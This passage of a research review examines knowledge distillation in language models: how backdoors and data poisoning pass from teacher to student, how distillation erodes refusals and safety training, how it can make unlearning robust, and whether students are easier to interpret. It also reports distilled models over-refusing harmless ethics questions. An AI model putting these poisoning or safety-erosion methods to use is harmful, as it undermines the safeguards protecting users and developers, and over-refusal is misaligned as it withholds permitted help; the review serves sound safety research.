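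In one experiment, Qwen students whose teachers were trained with the trigger at the end refused more triggered inputs as the number of triggered distillation prompts increased. They refused 0.2% of these inputs after distillation with no triggered prompts, 7.0% with 60, 95.0% with 150 and 97.9% with 300. However, students exposed to the trigger did not always learn to respond only to that exact string. With the trigger at random positions, 300 triggered prompts raised the refusal rate to 34.9%, but wrong strings caused refusals just as often.

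*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), a study of image models, reports that backdoors generally transfer when the trigger occurs naturally in the distillation data. The triggers used by De Muri and colleagues largely meet this condition because they are made of common words that appear separately in the data. The backdoor passed on through numbers in *Beyond Owls* is an exception, but a student trained only on the numbers needed about 3.4 million examples before it first showed the behaviour.

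The number of triggered examples often matters more than their share of the data, so a low percentage can understate the exposure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on different amounts of clean and poisoned data and found that the amount of clean data had little effect on the attack success rate. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result from 161 runs that fine-tuned an agent, without a teacher, to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up almost half of the data.

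The number of poisoned examples required varies widely. Around 1,000 were usually enough for the hidden tool calls and 150 for the "tq" refusal in Qwen students, whereas Luo and colleagues needed only 10 prompts because the student saw each one many times. Developers therefore can't rely on a single safe threshold, and adding clean data may not weaken the backdoor.

### Clean examples can strengthen a backdoor

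Adding clean data to the distillation set can make a backdoor possible. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student with the same base model never answered in German after training on them. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the student answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

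Longer training does not explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. In a separate series with 30,000 lists in total, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists came from the German-speaking teacher, and fell to zero when all of them came from that teacher. When the researchers removed the trigger names from the prompts, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

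Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Each contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the student can learn to associate the teacher's unusual choices with either. If it associates them with the task, it will answer normal questions in English. Adding clean examples of the same task without the name teaches the student to associate those choices with the name instead.

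A simple regression model makes this precise. It estimates the share *T* of the teacher's trait that a student shows when an ordinary question contains the trigger:

$$T = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, during training. Clarke and colleagues chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 to illustrate the model. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *T* is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises *T* to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015) = 0.76, while adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 0.03.

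This agrees with the finding that replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. But the researchers treat the model as a simplified hypothesis, partly because it cannot explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learnt the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

The effect also occurs without a teacher. Qwen3-8B was trained on 600 requests from a user named Michael, each answered with an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. The model adopted a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of its answers, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, raised the rate on prompts mentioning Michael to 71.9%.

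Clarke and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a backdoor could arise without an attacker when developers merge several specialist models into one student. If one specialist has an unintended trait, that specialist's subject could act as the trigger, while the other specialists' answers provide the clean contrast. The student might then show the trait only on that subject.

### A clean teacher with poisoned data

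An attacker who cannot alter the teacher may still be able to poison the distillation data. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with image classifiers in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*. Their training loss had one term for matching the dataset's labels and another for matching the teacher's probabilities.

The first experiment used ordinary poisoned images, such as a deer with a small white patch in the corner and the false label "frog". The label trained the student to answer "frog", while the clean teacher, unaffected by the patch, trained it to answer "deer". When the student learnt only from the labels, the attack success rate was close to 100% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The rate fell as the teacher's part of the loss was given more weight, and was almost zero when the student learnt only from the teacher. A clean teacher can therefore remove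 a simple backdoor from poisoned data if its probabilities have enough weight in the loss.

This protection failed when the clean teacher itself made mistakes. The researchers altered the deer images slightly so that the teacher classified them as frogs, then added the patch. The teacher's predictions therefore matched the wrong labels, and the attack success rate stayed above roughly 80% even when the student learnt only from the teacher. The test images had the patch but not the other alterations, so the student had learnt the patch as a trigger for frogs, although the teacher never had.

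When the attacker altered 10% of the deer images, or about 1% of the whole dataset, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time. When all the deer images had poisoned versions, it succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, even as the student shrank from 11.2 to 3.0 million parameters. The attacker had to know which altered images the teacher would misclassify, and the experiments covered only one pair of classes per dataset. It is therefore unclear how easily an attacker could find text that exploits a clean language model's mistakes in the same way.

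## What distillation removes: refusals, safety training and suppressed abilities

Developers usually want a student to keep its teacher's good conduct as well as its abilities. But a habit of refusing dangerous requests, like a backdoor with a rare trigger, can fail to transfer because the distillation data may rarely elicit it. Distillation can also weaken safety training that the student already had. Failure to transfer is sometimes useful, since a developer may not want the student to inherit a dangerous ability or a backdoor.

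### The safety stage that R1's students missed

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, describes several training stages. The first round of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning. DeepSeek had the resulting model solve mathematics, coding and other problems, and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, partly from the training data of its earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3. After fine-tuning on this collection, DeepSeek ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded safe answers. The safety reward came from a separate model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

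R1's six students, which have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, learnt from the same collection without reinforcement learning. They therefore never went through the safety stage, and the version of R1 that wrote most of their training text had not gone through it either. Three quarters of the examples were mathematics and code, which rarely call for a refusal.

Even the finished R1 would have been only a moderately safe teacher. DeepSeek's service adds a filter that searches conversations for keywords and has DeepSeek-V3 review any that match. On an in-house test, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of questions without this filter and 8.5% with it. The filter is not part of R1's weights, so a student that copies R1's raw answers cannot inherit it.

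### Changes in recognizing and refusing risky requests

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six students on a Chinese safety benchmark. Multiple-choice questions measured whether a model recognized risky content, and open questions measured whether it refused. The researchers compared each student with the "Instruct" version of a related model, meaning the version that its developer had trained for chat. The first figure in each cell is for the Instruct model and the second is for the student:

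| Student | Recognizes risky content | Refuses risky questions | Gives harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.50% → 54.44% | 58.96% → 58.96% | 15.77% → 7.13% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.01% → 66.50% | 64.15% → 60.48% | 7.13% → 3.02% |
| Llama 8B | 69.18% → 76.45% | 60.69% → 59.40% | 3.67% → 3.02% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.64% → 81.88% | 63.93% → 59.40% | 0.00% → 1.30% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.68% → 82.13% | 63.71% → 62.85% | 0.00% → 0.86% |
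| Llama 70B | 87.43% → 82.58% | 52.48% → 55.08% | 6.91% → 3.46% |

On this benchmark, four of the six students were worse than the Instruct models at recognizing risky content, and all six were worse at recognizing discrimination, by up to 25 percentage points. But refusal rates changed much less, and four students gave fewer harmful answers.

English-language tests gave a worse picture of the largest student. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared it with R1 and with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it started from. The table shows how often each responded safely:

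| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Attempts to misuse a code-running tool | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Instructions to carry out a phishing attack | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than Llama 3.3 on every test. Reasoning does not inevitably make a model less safe, because OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini responded safely in 70% to 95% of cases. The student's phishing messages were also slightly more skilful than Llama's, averaging 1.96 out of 5 against 1.61, so greater ability can make each failure to refuse more harmful.

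On two of the tests, the student was less safe than both Llama 3.3 and R1. If it had only moved from Llama's behaviour towards R1's, it should have scored between them. Fine-tuning may have damaged Llama's safety training, or the earlier version of R1 that wrote most of the training text may have been less safe than the finished one.

### Failure to inherit and erosion

A student can end up unsafe because it did not inherit the teacher's safety training or because distillation eroded its own. The second explanation is possible only if the student had safety training before distillation. Zhang and colleagues treat the Instruct models as the students' starting points, but Yamaguchi and colleagues report that the Llama 8B and Qwen 7B students started from pretrained models without chat training, so these two had no earlier safety training to lose. A difference in safety between them and the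 Instruct models shows only that chat training and distillation produced different results. Llama 3.3 70B already had safety training, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning degraded it.

Two controls would distinguish between the explanations. The first would train the same chat model on the same problems, but with human-written solutions. If this model became just as unsafe, the teacher's answers would not be needed to explain the loss of safety. The second would train a student on answers the same teacher gave before its safety stage. Any difference between this student and one trained on the finished teacher's answers would show how much of that stage had transferred.

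Suppose a chat model refuses 80% of harmful requests before distillation and 60% afterwards. If both controls refuse 50%, training on this kind of problem lowered the refusal rate by 30 points, and the teacher's safety stage raised it by 10. Comparing the model only before and after distillation would show a 20-point loss but not the safety the student inherited. Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues compared finished models, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

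Safety training can erode even without an outside teacher. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used the same model as teacher and student. The teacher saw a harmful request with a short cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The student saw the request without the cue and learnt to match the teacher's probabilities. After each update, the student became the next teacher. The training used only 20 requests, all of which the original model had refused or answered safely.

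Compliance with harmful requests on a separate test rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B when the teacher wrote the answers and the cue was "Excellent". Compliance reached 47% to 57% when the student wrote the answers. The cue did not make the original models more compliant, so the first teacher had no unsafe tendency to pass on. Under the control cue "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.

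The researchers suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, where much of a model's safety training takes effect, and that repeated updates amplify this change. Consistent with this, the original and trained models differed most at the start of the answer. Larger models also lost more of their safety, perhaps because they respond more strongly to the cue.

This does not show that the same process made R1's students less safe. They were trained on a fixed set of text, mostly mathematics and code, and random harmless prompts caused no misalignment in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment. However, when the researchers searched for harmless prompts that would push the model towards unsafe answers during training, training on those alone raised Qwen3 14B's compliance to as much as 83%. They also chose the training stage that scored highest for harmfulness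 on a validation set, so these figures show how far erosion can go, not what is typical.

### Evaluations from 2026

Kini and colleagues found a large loss of safety in distilled reasoning models. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the safety score was 80% for ordinary chat models and 20% for the distilled ones. Other changes went in different directions:

| Test | Chat models | Distilled models |
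|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless questions about ethics | 0.52% | 32.00% |
| Declines questions about events after its training data ends | 24.52% | 8.15% |
| Reveals personal data after examples that encourage disclosure | 96.53% | 49.70% |
| Toxicity score with neutral instructions | 17.72% | 20.28% |

The distilled models refused more requests they should have answered and fewer they should have declined, but they protected personal data better. A single refusal rate would not show most of these differences. The comparison models were also not always the ones the students were built from. Kini and colleagues compared R1's smallest student with a general Qwen chat model, but according to Zhang and colleagues, that student was built from a Qwen model specialized in mathematics. Some of the differences may therefore come from pretraining rather than distillation.

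Distilled models can learn to refuse. Like R1's students, Qwen3-8B had no reinforcement learning of its own, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it refused more readily than they did. Unlike them, it learnt partly through on-policy distillation, and its teacher had completed every stage of training. Either difference might have contributed, but the base models and training data also differed.

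R1's students did inherit some of their refusal behaviour from it. For requests that the Llama 8B student sometimes refused and sometimes answered, the first sentence of its reasoning often determined whether it refused, and two first sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to different outcomes. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the Qwen 7B student. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students learnt these associations from R1.

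Training on a teacher's safe answers gives mixed results. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), one of R1's students gained 25.3% in safety after training on data from Qwen3-8B, but its reasoning became worse. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that three chat models became more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) after training meant to help them resist such prompts. In a preliminary experiment with only simple refusals, jailbreak success fell by 6.67 points in Llama-3-8B and 1.71 in Qwen3-8B but rose by 6.98 in Gemma-2-2B. All three models also became worse at mathematics.

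A student that rarely refuses may still recognize harmful requests. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) used an added instruction to make reasoning models, including some distilled from R1, respond more safely. Each model then acted as its own teacher and learnt to respond that way without the instruction. This balanced safety and reasoning better than distillation from an outside teacher did, which suggests that the models already had some of the ability they needed to respond safely.

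### Leaving a hidden ability behind

The difference between what a model does and what it could do also matters when developers want to remove an ability, such as knowledge of biological weapons learnt in pretraining. Unlearning methods train the model to stop showing this knowledge, but they usually hide it without removing it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student would copy a model's visible behaviour without its hidden ability. They pretrained small models themselves so that they knew what data each had been trained on. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and aimed to remove the Korean. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on arithmetic, and aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

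The first step was to hide the ability. One of the three unlearning methods trained the model to give every token nearly the same probability on the unwanted material while preserving its predictions elsewhere. In the arithmetic model, this reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.75% to 1.25%, and on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%.

The researchers then used this model to teach a student with the same architecture and random initial weights. They trained the student by logit distillation on the original kinds of text, including the Korean and the multiplication problems. The student learnt only from the teacher's probabilities, which were almost uniform on this material, so it had little to learn the unwanted ability from. Adding the ordinary next-token loss would probably have undone this, because the student could then have learnt Korean directly from the text.

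To test whether the ability was gone, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the unwanted material for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and reported the highest recovery at each point. Models that had only gone through unlearning recovered quickly, but the distilled students recovered much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never seen the material.

The benefit of distillation also depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, the least successful unlearning method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted operations and only 62% on the wanted ones. Distilling that teacher still slowed recovery, but by less.

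### Why the student's starting weights matter

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that models that behave almost identically can differ in how quickly they learn an unwanted ability. The teacher had never been trained on the unwanted material. One student started with random weights and the other with the weights of the original model, which had the full ability. Both learnt to match the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly. When the researchers then fine-tuned them on the unwanted material, the student that had started with random weights learnt the ability about as slowly as the teacher, while the other recovered it quickly.

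The second student's starting weights already contained the ability, which its teacher never had, and distillation had only hidden it. The same problem would arise if a developer distilled an unlearned teacher into a student that had learnt the dangerous material in its own pretraining. It might also affect Mistral's smaller models, which start as reduced copies of their teachers.

Starting from random weights is expensive. In the main experiment, the students trained for as many steps as the original models had needed in pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper method that only partly erases the unlearned model before using it as the student:

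$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to erase and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each new weight is 40% of the old one plus 6% of a random value. The unlearned model then teaches this damaged copy until the copy regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks or has gone through the pretraining data once.

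Higher values of α made the hidden ability harder to recover but required more training. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while perfect filtering would require labelling all of it.

The evidence from a more realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B and tested the model's knowledge of biological and cyber weapons. The method slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. They think the model had too little training to recover, since the distillation data was only 0.015% of the size of its original pretraining data.

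### What the teacher does not express

These results suggest that a student tends not to acquire what its teacher does not express on the distillation data. Lee and colleagues' students that started from random weights support this, as does the disappearance of most rare-trigger backdoors. R1's students are consistent with it but are only weak evidence, because the model that wrote most of their training text had not yet undergone the safety training.

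The rule has to refer to the teacher's probabilities, not to the meaning of the text. Subliminal learning then fits the rule, because a teacher that prefers cats also gives slightly different probabilities to numbers.

The starting weights help explain why the preference for cats transferred and the Korean did not. Students in the number experiments usually share the teacher's base model and already have a concept of cats. A student with random weights would have to learn an entire language from any faint traces left in the teacher's probabilities, and those traces might not move its weights in a useful direction.

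A shared starting point might weaken this protection, since the teacher and student in the digit experiment described earlier began with the same random weights. A stricter test of unlearning would therefore start the student from the teacher's random weights from before pretraining. If the student then recovered the hidden ability more quickly, some trace of it must have passed through the teacher's probabilities.

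### Distilling a backdoored model to clean it

The starting weights also matter for removing backdoors. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, studied image encoders, networks that turn pictures into features for other models. A backdoored encoder can make any classifier built on it mislabel images that contain the trigger. The defender has a small set of clean images but does not know the trigger or whether the encoder has a backdoor.

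The researchers considered three starting points for the student. Starting from the backdoored encoder's weights gives an accurate student that is likely to keep the backdoor. A student that starts from random weights is less likely to have the backdoor, but it learns too little from the small dataset to be accurate. The best compromise was to train a new encoder on the clean images and then distil into it. Fine-tuning the backdoored teacher on clean images before distillation also helped.

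Distillation reduced the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that received the attacker's chosen label, from 80.87% to 27.51% across two kinds of attack and four image datasets, while accuracy fell by 6.35%. The method can fail if the trigger appears in the supposedly clean images, as with the high-variance trigger described earlier.

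## Is a distilled model simpler inside?

Two models can behave almost identically while only one of them has a hidden ability, as Lee and colleagues' unlearning experiments showed. To rule this out, an auditor has to examine how the model works inside. A student is usually smaller than its teacher, but whether it is easier to examine depends on what "simpler" means. A simpler model could have fewer parts that matter for a given task, or parts that each do one clear job. It could also use the same algorithm as its teacher, so that whatever researchers have learnt about the teacher also applies to the student. Distillation can produce one of these without the others.

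### Fewer parts, each more important

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each token separately. A "circuit" is a set of heads and MLPs that together carry out a task. To test whether a part belongs to a circuit, interpretability researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its output with an uninformative average, and measure how much worse the model does.

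*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT2 (124 million parameters, 12 layers) with its student DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters, 6 layers). Both models had to continue a sequence of numbers set in filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". The paper scored each model by the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number given, which averaged 6.12 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student. The teacher therefore made the correct number about 450 times as likely as the last one given, and the student about 43 times.

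The researchers went layer by layer, kept every head and MLP whose ablation lowered this score by at least 20%, and traced which connections between them mattered. When they ablated everything outside the resulting circuit, the score fell by only 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. When they ablated the circuit instead, the score fell below zero in both. Each circuit therefore contained most of what its model needed for the task, and the student's circuit had far fewer parts.

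The student had no counterpart to one important attention head in the teacher. Earlier researchers had named it the "similar member" head because it seemed to detect repeated items, but Haskins and Adams found that it mainly records the previous number in the sequence. The student also lacked an MLP that had pushed the teacher slightly towards repeating the last number, so its absence was an improvement. A single MLP in the student seemed to perform the functions of two in the teacher.

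The student relied much more heavily on the heads it still had. The table shows how much of the score each model lost when the researchers ablated one head:

| What the head does | Loss in GPT2 | Loss in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Records the previous number | 27.8% | No matching head |
| Detects the numbers in the text | 33.2% | 87.7% |
| Moves them to the final token | 41.6% | 72.8% |
| Computes the next number | 34.9% | 77.6% |

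Haskins and Adams think the student lacks the capacity for the backup heads that partly compensate for a missing head in the teacher. But the percentages exaggerate the difference, because the student's score was lower to begin with. Ablating the head that moves the numbers lowered the score by about 2.5 logits in the teacher and 2.7 in the student. Ablating the head that detects them lowered it by about 2.0 in the teacher and 3.3 in the student.

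The researchers found the same pattern in two other pairs. One was BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions, with its student DistilBERT. The other was Llama 3.1 8B with Minitron 4B, which started as a copy of the Llama model with half the layers removed. The table gives the average loss from ablating one part, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student | Ratio |
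|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 and DistilGPT2 | 3.1% (1.7–4.7) | 12.2% (6.4–18.8) | 4.0 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% (3.4–9.6) | 16.9% (10.7–23.5) | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 0.8% (0.6–1.2) | 2.2% (1.6–2.9) | 2.6 |

All three students have half as many layers as their teachers. Spreading the same total loss over half as many parts would double the average, so only a ratio above 2 suggests an effect beyond the smaller number of layers. The excess is clearest for GPT2, though the intervals are wide. In the Llama pair, the student scored slightly higher than its teacher on the number task, so a low starting score cannot explain its greater losses. The pattern also appeared on factual questions, where 1.9% of Minitron's parts each accounted for more than a tenth of its score, compared with 0.7% of Llama's.

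The six models did not include a small model trained without a teacher, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of having half the layers.

An auditor has fewer places to look in a smaller circuit, but each may be harder to interpret. Ablating BERT's head for detecting numbers lowered the teacher's score by 6.6%, while ablating the matching head in DistilBERT lowered the student's score by 100%. Haskins and Adams suggest that the student's head also carries information about neighbouring words, which the teacher's head does not seem to do. Similar-looking parts can also differ in importance. Two matching MLPs, one in each model, had almost the same pattern of activations, but ablating them lowered BERT's score by 77% and DistilBERT's by only 5%.

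### Three features in two dimensions

A part of a model can do several jobs because of superposition. Researchers think that when a model has more features, such as "this text is in French", than dimensions, the directions for those features overlap, just as the directions for "owl" and an unrelated number can.

Take three features, A, B and C. In three dimensions, each can have an axis of its own, and the activity of one has no effect on the readings of the others. In two dimensions, the most even arrangement places them 120 degrees apart:

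$$a=(1,\,0), \qquad b=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad c=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad a\cdot b=b\cdot c=a\cdot c=-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Each direction has length 1, so these products are also the cosines of the angles between the directions. If the model reads a feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation, and only A is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A model that treats negative readings as zero recovers the correct strengths. If A and B are both active, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B each appear at half their true strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

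Superposition therefore causes little interference when features seldom occur together, but it makes single neurons hard for an auditor to interpret. If the two axes in the example are neurons, the first one changes whenever any of the three features is active. The idea is plausible and useful, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as still a hypothesis for large language models.

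A student with narrower layers than its teacher has fewer dimensions, so it must drop some features or overlap them more. This doesn't apply to DistilGPT2, which has fewer layers than its teacher but the same width. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into candidate features, to estimate how much width the features of Pythia-410M require. The estimates for the three layers it studied ranged from 1,065 to 1,186 dimensions. Pythia-410M has 1,024, so by this estimate even a student as wide as its teacher would be slightly too narrow.

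The study also found that a student could drop about 25,000 features of low importance with little loss in performance. Importance here means a feature's average squared activation, which is low for any feature that is rarely active. A feature that detects a rare trigger could therefore be among the first dropped. This would fit the disappearance of rare-trigger backdoors, but it is inferred from the definition of importance, not measured in a backdoored model.

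### Do smaller models have clearer parts?

Larger models know more, so they may pack more features into each neuron (superposition) and spread each task over more attention heads, which makes circuits more diffuse. Singh (2026) suggests this in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, but does not measure it. If the hypothesis is right, a small student would be easier to interpret than a large teacher.

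Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They studied "Rosetta Neurons", which recur in models trained independently of each other. To find them, they ran two models on the same 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. They counted a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match. They repeated this with models from four families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

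The number of recurring neurons grew with model size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons:

$$R = k\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.5 \lesssim \alpha \lesssim 0.7$$

Here *N* is the total number of neurons, *R* is the number that recur, and *k* is a constant that depends on the model families. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many recurring ones, so their share falls to about 40% of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and did not show this pattern, which suggests that the matching procedure alone did not produce the trend.

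The recurring neurons were also more selective in larger models. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by how strongly a neuron's output favours a small set of tokens. Average selectivity rose with model size for recurring neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. In image models, they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron shared a visual feature. The share of neurons that passed this test rose with model size among recurring neurons and fell among the others.

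One recurring neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia responded to JavaScript. The researchers used its activations to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means finding all the JavaScript and nothing else. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but did not recur in other models scored 0.09.

Their explanation is that a model can give only a limited number of features their own neurons, and does so for the features that most reduce its loss. If the importance of the *r*th most useful feature falls as *r*<sup>−β</sup>, with β above 1, the number of well-isolated features grows as *N*<sup>1/β</sup>. The measured exponents would correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. This theory predicted the growing gap in selectivity, but it assumes that superposition occurs and is not a test of whether it does.

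These results complicate the idea that larger models are simply more tangled. A larger model has more neurons with a clear function, and those neurons are more selective, but they make up a smaller share of the total because it also has many more neurons without one. Dravid and colleagues caution that their measures of selectivity are only proxies. They also compared independently trained models, so a student might not follow the same pattern as an ordinary model of its size.

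*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) directly examined three kinds of circuit in six models and found that the design of the attention heads mattered more than the number of parameters. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their computation to save memory, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads and failed cleanly under ablation. In models of comparable size with standard attention, circuits were more diffuse and varied with the input. A student that uses a different kind of attention from its teacher could therefore be easier or harder to study for reasons unrelated to its size.

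Larger models need not be harder to interpret if developers train them to be interpretable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained models to route their predictions through concepts with human-readable labels. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, larger models predicted these concepts more accurately and relied on them more. This evidence comes from the models' developer, Guide Labs, and its own measures, and most teacher models have not been trained this way.

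### Does the student use the same algorithm?

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares GPT2 and DistilGPT2 on two tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had mapped in GPT2. One task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". GPT2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. DistilGPT2 may favour the name that occurs twice, though the researchers did not test this.

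Haskins and Adams found no head in the student that copied the right name to the end, as certain heads in the teacher do. A head in the student's last layer was a loose match, but it attended much less to that name. The student therefore did not have a working version of the teacher's circuit.

The other task is to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The student kept most of this ability, giving later years a total probability of 0.750, compared with 0.855 for GPT2. The teacher uses an attention head in its layer 9, counting from 0, to compare the years. A head in the student's layer 4 had almost the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945.

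Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student moved this mechanism to an earlier layer, and that a circuit survives if it fits within the student's depth. A simpler explanation is that the head was copied from the teacher, since DistilGPT2 started with weights from about half of GPT2's layers. Each layer has 12 numbered heads, and the student's head for comparing years has the same number as the teacher's. The student's heads for detecting and moving numbers in Haskins and Adams' study match the teacher's in the same way. These matches would be unlikely if the student had learned the heads from scratch. The head that disappeared may have been in a layer that the developers did not copy. A student that starts from unrelated weights might therefore preserve much less of its teacher's internal structure.

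Haskins and Adams found that, in both teacher and student, the same head compares years and computes the next number. A researcher who had studied only one of these tasks could have concluded that the head served only that task.

Haskins and Adams proposed a score for how closely a student's internal workings match its teacher's on a task:

$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(t,s)\in M} S(t,s)\,\bigl(1-|I_t-I_s|\bigr)$$

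*M* contains every teacher part *t*, paired with the student part *s* that has the most similar activations. *S* measures that similarity, and each *I* is the loss from ablating a part, divided by the largest such loss in the same model. GPT2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.945 on the number task, but they also scored 0.918 on the task with names and 0.940 on sequences of number words, both of which the student fails. Most parts hardly matter for any one task, so for most pairs both values of *I* are close to zero and the pair adds almost its full similarity to the score. A high score therefore doesn't show that the student uses the teacher's algorithm, or that it can do the task at all.

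A student can differ internally from its teacher even when it has as much capacity. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained small networks to imitate a single MLP and found that students with as many neurons as the teacher did not learn all of its neurons.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives more support to the idea that distillation simplifies models. It studied interactions, the joint effects of several input words on a model's output. Distilled students relied on fewer strong interactions than the same kinds of model without distillation, and these interactions overlapped more with their teachers'. The comparison included students that had only ordinary fine-tuning, so small size or further training alone does not explain the difference. However, interactions do not identify the heads or neurons that produce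 these effects, so two models could share interactions and still compute them differently.

### Features before and after distillation

A crosscoder compares two models more directly. It learns one dictionary of features from both models' activations on the same text, which shows which features they share and which only one uses. Baek and Tegmark (2025) applied this method to students of reasoning models in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*. Haskins and Adams report that the study found distillation reshapes the features and gives the student specialized mechanisms for reasoning. Such a student is more than a reduced copy of its teacher, so an auditor could not rely on a list of the teacher's features alone.

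On-policy distillation may change the student less. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used crosscoders to compare a student before and after training with each of three teachers, on about 3 million tokens. For each token, it took the features that were active before or after training and calculated the share that were active at only one of those times. That share averaged 12% with one teacher and 8% with the other two. For example, if 100 features are active before training and six of them are replaced by others, the share is 12 out of 106, or about 11%. The student therefore still used most of the features it had before distillation, and an auditor could learn a lot by comparing it with its earlier version.

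### Making the student copy the teacher's circuits

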